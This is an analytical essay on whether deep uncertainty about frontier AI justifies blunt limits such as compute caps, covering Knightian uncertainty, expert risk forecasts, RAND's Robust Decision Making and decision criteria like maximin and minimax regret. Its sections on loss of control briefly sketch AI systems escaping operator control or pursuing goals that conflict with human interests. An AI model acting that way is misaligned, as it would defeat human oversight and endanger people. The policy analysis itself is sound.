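# Robust decision-making under deep uncertainty and the case for simple AI limits

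## The argument from deep uncertainty to simple limits

Decision-making under deep uncertainty is a branch of policy analysis for cases where nobody can say which model of the future is right, or where the people involved cannot agree on one. Its usual advice is to look for policies that would work tolerably well across many possible futures, even if another policy would do better under the best forecast. Some economists and bank regulators go further and argue that if the future is that hard to model, regulators should stop fine-tuning their rules and impose a few simple limits.

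That argument became prominent after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when it was applied to how much capital banks should hold. It can also be applied to frontier AI, the general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Developers, governments and researchers disagree about how such systems could go wrong and how likely that is. A regulator could set a simple limit, such as a maximum size for any model that is trained, without first settling that disagreement.

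### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), used "risk" for situations where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from statistics of past experience. A new drug that may damage the liver is an example of risk. As Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues point out in *Dark Speculation* (2025), doctors already know what liver damage is and how it harms a patient. They don't yet know how often a given dose causes it, but trials can estimate that.

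Knight kept "uncertainty" for situations in which nobody can form a group of similar cases, usually because the situation is nearly unique. The possible outcomes may still be easy to list. In 1937, John Maynard Keynes gave the example of the price of copper twenty years ahead, and said there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of any particular price (quoted in Phillips-Robins, *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, 2022). Later writers call this Knightian uncertainty.

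In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, the research organisation RAND defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that links the main forces in a system, the probabilities to use, or the value to place on the outcomes. Loss of human control over an advanced AI system is an example. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, describes its probability as "particularly contested" and attributes the dispute partly to the difficulty of extrapolating from the available evidence. To estimate that probability, an analyst would first need a model of how a system escapes its operators' control, and the experts do not share one. Carpenter and colleagues think nobody can even list the relevant harmful events for frontier AI, so an analyst has no definite set of events to assign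 probabilities to.

Knight was describing a lack of evidence. RAND's definition, which includes the words "cannot agree", also covers disagreement between experts who are each quite sure of their own figure. A regulator who hears 1% from one expert and 50% from another, and has no good way to choose between them, faces deep uncertainty even though neither expert does.

Phillips-Robins calls deep uncertainty "an incoherent concept in practical policymaking", arguing that regulators have to act anyway and that every act implies some estimate of the odds.

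### Blunt limits and detailed rules

A blunt limit is a rule that depends on one or a few easily measured quantities and ignores everything else. An AI example is a ban on training any model using more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations, which is one form of compute threshold. A regulator needs to know only the number of operations, because the ban applies regardless of what the model can do, who will use it or what safeguards the developer has built.

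A detailed rule's requirements depend on many facts about the system. A detailed AI rule might require a developer to run prescribed tests for dangerous capabilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, and then add safeguards that depend on the results and on whether the model will be released to the general public or to a few vetted laboratories. The ban treats two models the same if they took the same amount of computation to train, while the detailed rule might allow only one of them to be sold.

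### The five premises

The full case for a blunt limit on frontier AI requires the following premises, each followed by a reference to the section that tests it.

1. Uncertainty about frontier AI is deep. (*Judging whether uncertainty about frontier AI is deep*)
2. Under deep uncertainty one should choose robust policies, meaning policies that perform acceptably whichever of the plausible models is true. (*Choosing a decision criterion*; *Working out whether robustness calls for more restriction or less*)
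3. Simple rules are more robust than detailed ones. (*Estimating whether a simple rule would predict danger better*; *Testing the claim on bank capital rules*)
4. A usable simple quantity exists, one that a regulator can measure easily and that tracks the danger well enough. (*Choosing what an AI limit measures, and how it is revised*)
5. The cost of false positives is bearable. A false positive is a system that the limit restricts although it would have done no serious harm. (*Setting the threshold and counting false positives*)

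Therefore a blunt limit on frontier AI is justified.

These premises are different kinds of claims. Premise 2 is about how a reasonable person should choose, and no experiment will settle it. Premise 3 is an empirical generalisation that could hold for banks and fail for AI. Premise 5 depends on what people would lose if a harmless system never reached them, which is partly a matter of values. Evidence for one premise does little to support the others, so a striking result about bank failures, for example, would bear mainly on premise 3.

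### Where the argument comes from

People who argue from deep uncertainty to simple limits often start with Knight, but he did not draw that conclusion. His chapter on meeting uncertainty lists several remedies: pooling many cases, letting specialists bear the uncertainty, gaining more control over the future, predicting better, spreading losses over more people, and steering industry away from the more uncertain activities. The list does not include simple rules, and only the last remedy, which Knight mentions in a single sentence, resembles a limit on AI.

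Knight also held that when only a single instance is at issue, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable. This is awkward for anyone who cites him in support of premise 2. He thought sensible people never treat a case as wholly isolated, and the only exception he allowed was a decision that puts a person's entire fortune or life at stake. A possible AI catastrophe looks much more like that exception than like an ordinary business venture.

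The link between uncertainty and simplicity owes more to Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organisations actually make decisions. Simon observed that people in complex surroundings follow heuristics, which are simple decision rules that leave out some of the available information. His account was mainly descriptive. People settle for an option that is good enough because working out the best one would take too much effort.

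Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, and Vasileios Madouros, an economist there, turned the description into advice for regulators. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros 2012), a speech to central bankers at Jackson Hole, begins with a dog that catches a frisbee without needing physics, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros said policy should respond to every raindrop under risk, but may do better to respond only to thunderstorms under uncertainty, because simple rules are "more robust to ignorance". They concluded that a complex financial system calls for regulation "grounded in simplicity", and supported this with data on bank failures and with simulated markets.

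The speech gave five reasons for preferring simple rules, and they carry over to AI unevenly:

- Information is expensive to collect and process. This is a weak reason where only a few companies build the systems in question, since a regulator could afford to study each of them closely.
- Ignoring information can improve a prediction, because a complicated model tends to mistake accidents in past data for lasting patterns.
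- Weights estimated from the past may mislead when nobody knows the true probabilities.
- Complicated models do especially badly when data are short. For AI this is probably the strongest of the five, as nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate anything.
- Detailed rulebooks encourage people to tick boxes and protect themselves, and to lose sight of the larger danger.

The shortage of data counts in favour of a simple rule, but it also makes the right rule harder to pick. Good heuristics come from long experience, and Haldane and Madouros worried that few bank supervisors had worked through even one full crisis cycle, which they put at 20 to 30 years. Regulators of frontier AI have much less experience to draw on when they choose which simple quantity to limit.

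Besides simple rules, Haldane and Madouros wanted fewer, more experienced supervisors with a smaller rulebook and more room for judgement. Someone who cites them in favour of an AI limit that allows no judgement omits half of their proposal.

Later work in the same line has been more guarded. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, found that simple methods "can sometimes dominate" complex ones for calculating how much capital banks need. This is a much weaker claim than the general statement in premise 3. Trapanese, in *Regulatory complexity uncertainty and systemic risk*, still argues that uncertainty is a reason for simplicity, but speaks of rebalancing regulation toward it.

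Milton Friedman, one of the forebears Haldane and Madouros name, wanted central banks to expand the money supply at a fixed rate because they knew too little to do anything more sophisticated. Yet Phillips-Robins recounts that Friedman thought Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty was invalid. A person can evidently arrive at simple rules without premise 1. Refuting the claim that uncertainty about AI is deep would therefore remove one argument for a simple limit, but others would remain.

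### Simple, strict and robust

Much of the argument's appeal comes from treating simplicity, strictness and robustness as the same property. A rule is simple if it uses little information, strict if it restricts a lot, and robust if it performs acceptably across the plausible models of the world. Most combinations of these properties occur in actual rules.

The international leverage ratio for banks is simple and lax. It compares a bank's equity with its total assets, regardless of how risky those assets are. Haldane and Madouros noted that the agreed minimum of 3% would let a bank hold assets worth about 33 times its equity. They estimated that the largest banks would have needed a ratio of more than 7% to guard against failure in the crisis.

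The Volcker rule in the United States is strict and detailed. It bans banks from trading on their own account, which can be stated in one line. But regulators had to separate the forbidden trading from the market-making and hedging that the law still allowed, and the consultation document alone ran to 298 pages.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) offers a good example of a method that aims at robustness but is far from simple. Experts rate each possible preparation for an AI crisis in each of a set of scenarios, using two yes-or-no conditions and several three-point scales. A planner then looks for preparations that pass a combination of tests in many scenarios. The method does not weight the scenarios, so the result does not depend on anyone's forecast of which will happen. The table of ratings is so large that no single expert fills in all of it.

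Distinguishing these properties reveals a gap in the five premises. Premises 1 to 4 do not determine how strict the limit should be, and premise 5 requires only that its downsides not be too large. A ceiling at a hundred times the size of any model yet trained would be simple, but it would restrict nobody for now.

Strictness needs a separate justification, which Tokson (2024) offers in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. Tokson argues that when a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify, policymakers may follow maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson thinks AI is a prime case and prefers meaningful regulation now to a flexible policy of waiting. This argument supports acting early and firmly, but it doesn't justify looking at only one quantity. The measure Tokson endorsed, California's then-proposed SB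 1047, was a set of basic safety requirements for developers. Haldane and Madouros's case for simplicity and Tokson's case for precaution could together support a cap that is both blunt and strict, but anyone who combines them must defend both arguments.

Other authors start from the same uncertainty but reach different conclusions. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) treats uncertainty as a permanent feature of complex systems, much as Haldane and Madouros do, but argues that regulators should consider their rules provisional and have the authority to adapt them. RAND's methods also build in adjustment as new information arrives. In *Regulating artificial intelligence in a world of uncertainty*, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, prefers rules for particular uses and redress after harm has occurred. Redress is a sensible response to harms small enough to compensate,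 but a poor one to the catastrophes that worry Tokson.

Lawmakers working on frontier AI also have to choose between principles and specific rules, a choice easily confused with the one between detailed rules and blunt limits. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives as an example of a principle that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and as an example of a specific rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date sooner than principles and encourage box-ticking. The safety principle is short but not simple to apply, because a regulator has to weigh nearly everything about a system to decide whether it is safe. A compute cap is both specific and simple. Schuett and colleagues advise governments to begin mostly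 with principles, oversee closely how developers comply, build up expertise quickly, and move towards rules over time. One of their reasons is that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, which is the same condition that is supposed to favour a blunt limit. They also assume that regulators have little expertise and limited access to information. In that situation a blunt limit has a practical advantage that doesn't depend on deep uncertainty, because an agency can check one number long before it can judge whether a developer's safety practices are adequate.

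## Judging whether uncertainty about frontier AI is deep

A regulator considering a limit on frontier AI needs to know how fast capabilities will grow, how people might misuse them, whether operators could lose control of a system, what the technology is worth, and what the limit itself would do. Premise 1 treats uncertainty about all of these as one thing, but the premise can be true of one and false of another.

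### Four questions

Four questions help to show whether uncertainty on a given point is deep:

- Do experts share a causal model, meaning an account of what leads to what?
- Do their probabilities fall within a narrow range, such as a factor of two or three?
- Have comparable events happened before, often enough to count?
- Is the process that produces the data stable, so that last year's figures are a fair guide to next year's?

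A catastrophe can be unprecedented without being deeply uncertain. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists can still estimate the risk of one. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture.

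The table gives rough answers for frontier AI in December 2026. Misuse takes up two rows because fraud and weapons differ so much.

| | Shared causal model | Narrow range | Comparable events | Stable process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability growth | Partly | Only in the short term | Yes | Partly |
| Misuse for fraud and hacking | Yes | Fairly | Yes | Partly |
| Misuse for mass-casualty weapons | Partly | Unclear | Few | No |
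| Loss of control | No | No | No | No |
| Economic benefit | Partly | Fairly | Yes | Partly |
| Effect of regulation | No | No | Only in other industries | No |

### Capability growth

Forecasters can extrapolate the growth of AI capabilities from past results. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks by the hours a human expert needs to do them, and estimates the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fits the results for models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line. The curve doesn't explain the trend, but people who explain it differently can still use the curve to make similar short-term forecasts.

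Forecasters can also all be too cautious. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events. In April and May 2026 it asked how long a task the best model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated this task length at 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR now warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

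Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark went out of date even faster. The benchmark gives a system unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and the scoring method in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares the number of actions the system needs with a human baseline. Frontier models scored under 1% at the launch in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave that model 62.7% on 3 September, so anyone who had used the March scores to judge what AI could do would have been badly wrong within six months. By November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached about 70% on the standard setup. Scores also depend heavily on the software around the model. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own setup.

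Long-range forecasts are much less precise. LEAP defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it will do so by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Across LEAP's questions generally, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attributed about half the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Missing evidence and missing agreement, the two components of deep uncertainty, therefore both contribute substantially to the variation.

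### Misuse and loss of control

Cybercrime is the best-documented form of misuse. The FBI recorded losses of $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. These two forecasts are close enough that an insurer could still set premiums.

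Weapons that could kill very large numbers of people are harder to assess. Carpenter and colleagues describe an exercise, published in 2024, in which researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams would later choose a deadlier weapon, and an experiment with one generation of models can't show this.

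Loss of control does badly on all four questions, and expert estimates of its probability vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor report the results of a late-2022 forecasting tournament on the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median answer was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, with financial rewards for success, but few changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later project with 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. That gap overstates the typical one because of how participants were chosen, but the tournament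 did not select for disagreement and still found a wide spread.

In May and June 2026, LEAP surveyed experts about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave a 2% chance of this happening by 2100 if AI progresses slowly to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. These medians don't show how much the experts disagree. For a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert gave a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. The two groups differed much more on extinction in the 2022 tournament, which suggests that they disagree mainly about the most extreme outcomes.

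Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous reasons and can revise their answers over several rounds. The panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 was 21.5%, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval measures how precisely the survey estimated the panel's average, not the range of opinion, so it would shrink with more participants even if they disagreed just as much.

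The 21.5% also refers to a comparatively low threshold for catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm as catastrophic. They note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Much of the gap between those estimates and the 21.5% comes from the different definitions, so it isn't proof of deep uncertainty.

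### Benefits and the effect of regulation

Experts are unsure how much AI will change society, but they agree fairly well on the probabilities. LEAP asked them to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale of historic technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it would be at the level of electricity, 24% at the level of agriculture and 11% at the level of the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. The scale measures impact of any kind, so it is only a loose forecast of benefit, but 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive. A regulator could use figures like these in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with very wide margins.

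The effect of regulation is much less clear. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to assume "pragmatic and cost-effective" mitigations, the panel's estimated probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. They deliberately kept the description of those mitigations brief and acknowledge that participants may have imagined different policies, so the result can't be used to estimate the effect of a compute cap.

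*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND Delphi study, conducted in January and February 2025, in which 24 US experts rated 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. The experts thought incentives to find and disclose risks, along with voluntary safety standards, were the most promising. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest, and grew more sceptical about feasibility over the three rounds. These results are discouraging for advocates of a strict cap. But the experts rated only desirability and feasibility, so the study contains no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is or how far a cap would reduce that likelihood. A politically unpromising measure could also still work if a government adopted it.

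### Whether an AI catastrophe has a usable probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too weak to guide policy. They say a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and these estimates lack one. Past frequencies can't support the estimates because nothing sufficiently like AI-caused extinction has happened, and there is no theory comparable to the physics of asteroids. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record on similar questions.

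A thought experiment shows why a good forecasting record would not be enough. One forecaster always reports the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so greatly exaggerates very rare dangers. Suppose that the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second forecaster would be wrong on only about one question in a hundred, and the penalty on each would be tiny. Under a common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored better. If both answered the same questions, luck in the choice of questions would cancel out and the number would drop to roughly a hundred thousand, which is still far more than anyone will answer.

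They advise adopting measures that help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one, and rejecting restrictions on AI development. They add that such restrictions "are likely to increase" existential risk. This is a forecast of how an untried policy would affect an unprecedented event, so their own objections to forecasting apply to it.

Tokson replies that governments have long regulated dangers they could not quantify, including pandemics and climate change. He also thinks the estimates of extinction risk from AI are better supported than Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, because a forecaster can estimate the probability of each step leading to extinction and multiply the results. Someone would have to build extremely capable AI, its goals would have to conflict with human interests, and the conflict would have to end in human extinction. Each step has partial precedents,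 such as AI systems that already outperform people at particular tasks, systems that pursued the wrong objective, and species that humans have wiped out.

Breaking the problem into steps makes it easier to see where people disagree, but it doesn't make the answer precise. If reasonable estimates for each of the three steps, given the earlier ones, range from 10% to 60%, the product ranges from 0.1% to about 22%. That range is close to the gap between the sceptical and concerned forecasters.

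Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he says, a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart surveyed AI researchers in 2023 and found that between 38% and 51% put it that high, depending on the wording of the question. Tokson's "majority" holds only at the top of that range, though even 38% would worry most regulators.

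The two sides are closer on premise 1 than their tone suggests. Tokson calls the risks "genuinely uncertain", and Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend doing nothing. They disagree mostly about what a government may do while it remains ignorant, which is a dispute about premise 2.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) offer governments a way to act without first resolving that dispute. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Companies choose what to disclose about their systems, so a government that waits for strong evidence before passing any rule may never get it. Casper and colleagues conclude that a poor understanding of the risks is a reason to regulate, starting with rules that help people identify and study them. This reasoning supports a reporting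 trigger more than a cap.

#### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, object that a decision-maker can always assign some probability, even with very little evidence. Suppose a cap would cost $10 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The cap lowers expected cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. A regulator who rejects it is acting as if the chance were lower, and might as well state that judgment and defend it.

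Defenders of imprecise probabilities reply that turning down the cap shows only which side of 1% the regulator acted on, not that the regulator holds an exact belief. They represent a belief by a range of probabilities, or more generally a set of them, and call one option clearly better only if it does better at every value in the range. If the range is 0.12% to 20%, the $10 billion cap is worth having at some values and not at others, so neither accepting nor rejecting it is clearly better. If the cap cost $1 billion, it would be worth having at every value in the range, and if it cost $300 billion, at none.

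Before arguing about whether uncertainty is deep, a regulator can work out the break-even probability and check whether it falls inside the range of serious estimates. If it falls outside, the experts' disagreement doesn't affect this decision. Otherwise, the regulator needs a further criterion, such as maximin or minimax regret.

A Bayesian could respond by averaging the experts' forecasts. The simple average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean, another standard way of combining forecasts, is about 1.5%. A cap with a break-even point of 5% would pass on the simple average and fail on the geometric mean. Either method would give the regulator a single number, but the decision would depend largely on which method was used.

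### Robust Decision Making

Researchers at RAND developed Robust Decision Making for cases where analysts can't defend a single forecast. It uses computer models to find out when a policy would fail:

1. Analysts and decision-makers list the policy options, the uncertain factors outside their control, the models that link actions to outcomes, and the measures of success.
2. They run each option through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain factors. They do not need to say which futures are likely.
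3. They search the results for the conditions under which an option fails. A flood barrier might fail only where the sea rises quickly and the city also grows toward the coast.
4. They revise the option to deal with those failures and run it again. At the end, decision-makers compare the trade-offs between the options that remain.

If analysts applied Robust Decision Making to a compute cap, the uncertain factors might include how quickly developers learn to get the same capability from less computation. The cap would probably fail in futures where they learn fast, because a dangerous model could then be trained with less computation than the cap allows. Analysts might respond by adding a yearly review, or a rule that lowers the cap when efficiency passes a stated level. The result would be an adaptive plan, with an initial policy, a list of things to watch, and actions agreed in advance.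 Robust Decision Making often produces such plans, and they are usually more complicated than the option the analysts started with. Someone who accepts premises 1 and 2 could therefore follow RAND's method faithfully and not arrive at a blunt limit.

The method also needs a model that can generate the relevant futures. Analysts can build one for the spread of computing power or the growth of cybercrime. For loss of control, they would have to write the disputed mechanism into the model themselves, and a simulation can't reveal a kind of disaster that its builders left out. The method doesn't fully avoid probabilities either. An analyst who reports that a cap fails in 30% of simulated futures has said little about the real chance of failure, because the percentage depends on which futures the analyst sampled.

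Advocates of using the method in AI governance have sketched models of how developers, governments and users interact, but have not simulated them. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, uses the method's reasoning but not its computation. He argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what different organisations would do if prevention failed, and he wants those policies to include robustness standards. His main proposal is a registry run by a public authority. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what they would do in each of several scenarios, at what threshold they would act, and with what resources. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and organisations might forfeit a bond if they failed to act as promised. The registry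 could be valuable in a crisis, but it doesn't test whether a cap outperforms a detailed rule. Nor does the capability-based planning method described earlier, because it relies on expert ratings of crisis preparations.

Carpenter and colleagues propose reducing the uncertainty by having one team write detailed scenarios of AI disasters and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate their likelihood and cost. They take the idea from a US terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary attack, such as a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta. If this worked for AI, premise 1 would become less true over time, and a limit based on it would need an expiry date or a review.

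### Two signs of error

Calling everything about AI deeply uncertain is a sign of a weak argument. It ignores good information, such as the trend in task length and the FBI's loss figures. It also undermines the case for AI limits, because someone who knew nothing about AI would have no reason to limit computation in particular.

A subtler mistake is to treat the danger as unknowable but the effects of the limit as certain. The $10 billion cap had a break-even probability of 1% only because it was assumed to work. If its chance of preventing the catastrophe were between 10% and 90%, the break-even probability would be between about 1.1% and 10%. The cap might instead raise the risk by pushing development towards less careful companies or countries, in which case no probability of catastrophe would justify it. Opponents of limits make the same mistake when they dismiss forecasts of catastrophe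 as guesswork but confidently state how much innovation a limit would prevent.

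## Choosing a decision criterion

Premise 2 favours policies that perform "acceptably" across the plausible models, but decision theorists have defined that word in ways that can lead to opposite policies. Two of the best-known definitions, maximin and minimax regret, use no probabilities, so a regulator who can't choose between the experts' forecasts can still use them.

### Three criteria

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) sets out what every criterion needs. The decision-maker has a list of options and a list of states, or ways the world might turn out. A number w(c, s) measures how good the result would be if the decision-maker chose option c and state s were true. Decision theorists agree on ruling out an option if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, but they disagree about how to choose among the rest.

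- Expected value needs a probability p(s) for each state. It picks the option with the largest sum, over all states, of p(s) × w(c, s).
- Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which is the one with the largest value of min w(c, s), where the minimum is over states.
- Minimax regret starts from the regret of option c in state s, which is max w(d, s) − w(c, s), where the maximum is over all the options d. It picks the option whose largest regret across the states is smallest.

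According to *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, the mathematician Abraham Wald adapted maximin from John von Neumann's game theory by treating nature as an opponent who always chooses the worst state. In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage introduced minimax regret, which counts only the losses that a different choice would have avoided.

Theorists who study how to turn data into policy now use minimax regret more than any other approach, according to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of that literature. The review suggests interpreting the largest regret as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay for choosing wrongly. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend the criterion to elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. Manski thinks that under any criterion, a decision-maker who doesn't know the true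 state can call a choice reasonable, but not optimal.

### An invented example

Suppose a regulator can set no limits on frontier AI, require a detailed set of tests and safeguards, or impose a blunt cap. The world is either mild, meaning AI does little harm even without rules, or hazardous. The payoffs below are invented and measure net benefit to society in arbitrary units.

| | Mild world | Hazardous world | Worst result | Regret if mild | Regret if hazardous | Largest regret |
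|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | −100 | −100 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Detailed regime | 80 | −40 | −40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Blunt cap | 10 | −20 | −20 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Maximin selects the cap, while minimax regret selects the detailed regime, which never falls more than 20 units short of the best available result. Minimax regret ranks the cap last because the cap would give up 90 units of benefit in a mild world, and this criterion counts lost benefit the same as avoidable damage.

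Expected value depends on the probability p of the hazardous world. Having no limit is worth 100 − 200p, the detailed regime 80 − 120p and the cap 10 − 30p. Having no limit is best if p is below 1/4, the cap is best if p is above 7/9 (about 78%), and the detailed regime is best in between.

Someone who defends this cap by expected value has to believe that the hazardous world is very likely. They could avoid estimating that probability by using maximin instead, but they would then have to recommend the same cap even if the chance were one in a million.

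### Changing the options and the worlds

Small changes to the lists can change the answer. The next table shows what the two criteria recommend after four separate changes to the example.

| Change | Maximin picks | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cap | Detailed regime |
| Add a reckless option (200 if mild, −400 if hazardous) | Cap | No limit |
| Add a crash programme of defences (−150 if mild, 100 if hazardous) | Cap | Cap |
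| Add a catastrophic world: −20 with the cap, −10,000 otherwise | Cap | Cap |
| Add a catastrophic world: −10,000 whatever the regulator does | No choice: all tie | Detailed regime |

The reckless option might be a large subsidy for the fastest possible development. Neither criterion picks it, but adding it raises the best result in the mild world from 100 to 200. The largest regrets of the original options become 100 for no limit, 120 for the detailed regime and 190 for the cap, so minimax regret switches to no limit. This is strange because "no limit" is never the sole winner on expected value once the reckless option is on the list. The reckless option beats it when p is below 25%, the detailed regime beats it when p is above 25%, and all three tie when p is exactly 25%.

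A lobbyist who wanted lax rules could therefore propose something even laxer that nobody would adopt, and so get the lax rules from a regulator who follows minimax regret. A campaigner for the cap could do the same by proposing the crash programme of defences. That programme would be ruinously expensive in a mild world, but it does so well in a hazardous one that it makes every other option look worse there, and the cap comes out best among them.

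Adding a catastrophic world helps the cap even more. The cap would be the minimax regret choice for any loss above 110, far below the 10,000 used here. It would also be the choice if it reduced the 10,000 by only 91 units, because the other options would each have a largest regret of at least 91, and the cap's would still be 90. A supporter of the cap therefore only has to show that a catastrophic world belongs on the list and that the cap would help slightly in it.

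If the cap doesn't help at all in the catastrophic world, perhaps because training has become much more efficient, no option causes any regret there, and minimax regret again favors the detailed regime. Maximin doesn't distinguish between the options, because they all have the same worst result. Some versions break ties by comparing the next-worst results, which would again favor the cap.

An expected-value calculation also includes the catastrophic world, but weights it by its probability. If the cap works in that world and the only other possibility is a mild world, the cap has a higher expected value than no limit once the catastrophic world's probability exceeds about 0.9%. Under minimax regret, the cap is the better choice whether that probability is 10% or one in a billion.

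Much of what people credit to the criterion therefore comes from the lists of worlds and options. Manski says a list of states should be credible, meaning that it combines plausible theory with available data. He adds that decision theory deals only with listed states and doesn't attempt to handle possibilities nobody has thought of. This is a serious limitation if Carpenter and colleagues are right that nobody can draw up such a list for frontier AI. A reader can test the claim that minimax regret supports an AI cap by asking for the lists and checking whether the result changes after adding a world in which the cap fails.

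### Capping only some developers

If the choice were only between no limit and the cap, the minimax-regret choice would be a mix of the two. Capping 47% of frontier development and leaving the rest alone would reduce the largest regret to about 42, compared with 80 for no limit and 90 for a universal cap. If the detailed regime is also available, no mixture improves on its largest regret of 20. Manski favours such diversification because it limits the damage from either mistake. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that whenever it is unclear which of two options is better, minimax regret selects a random mixture of them if the rules allow one.

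Diversification suits medicine better than AI. Manski's calculation assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's results, but a single uncapped developer might harm everybody. If one such developer is enough to cause the whole loss, capping the others gives up benefits without preventing the loss. A regulator could instead toss a weighted coin to decide whether everyone faces the cap. That would improve the average result calculated before the toss, but society would then bear the full regret of whichever policy was chosen.

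### What each criterion takes for granted

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared decision criteria by their formal properties, or axioms. Puppe and Schlag (2006) update the results in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*. Maximin and minimax regret share several axioms. Both rank all the options consistently, rank one option above another if it is better in every state, and do not depend on how the states are labeled, so neither treats any state as more likely than another. Listing the same state twice doesn't change the ranking under either criterion.

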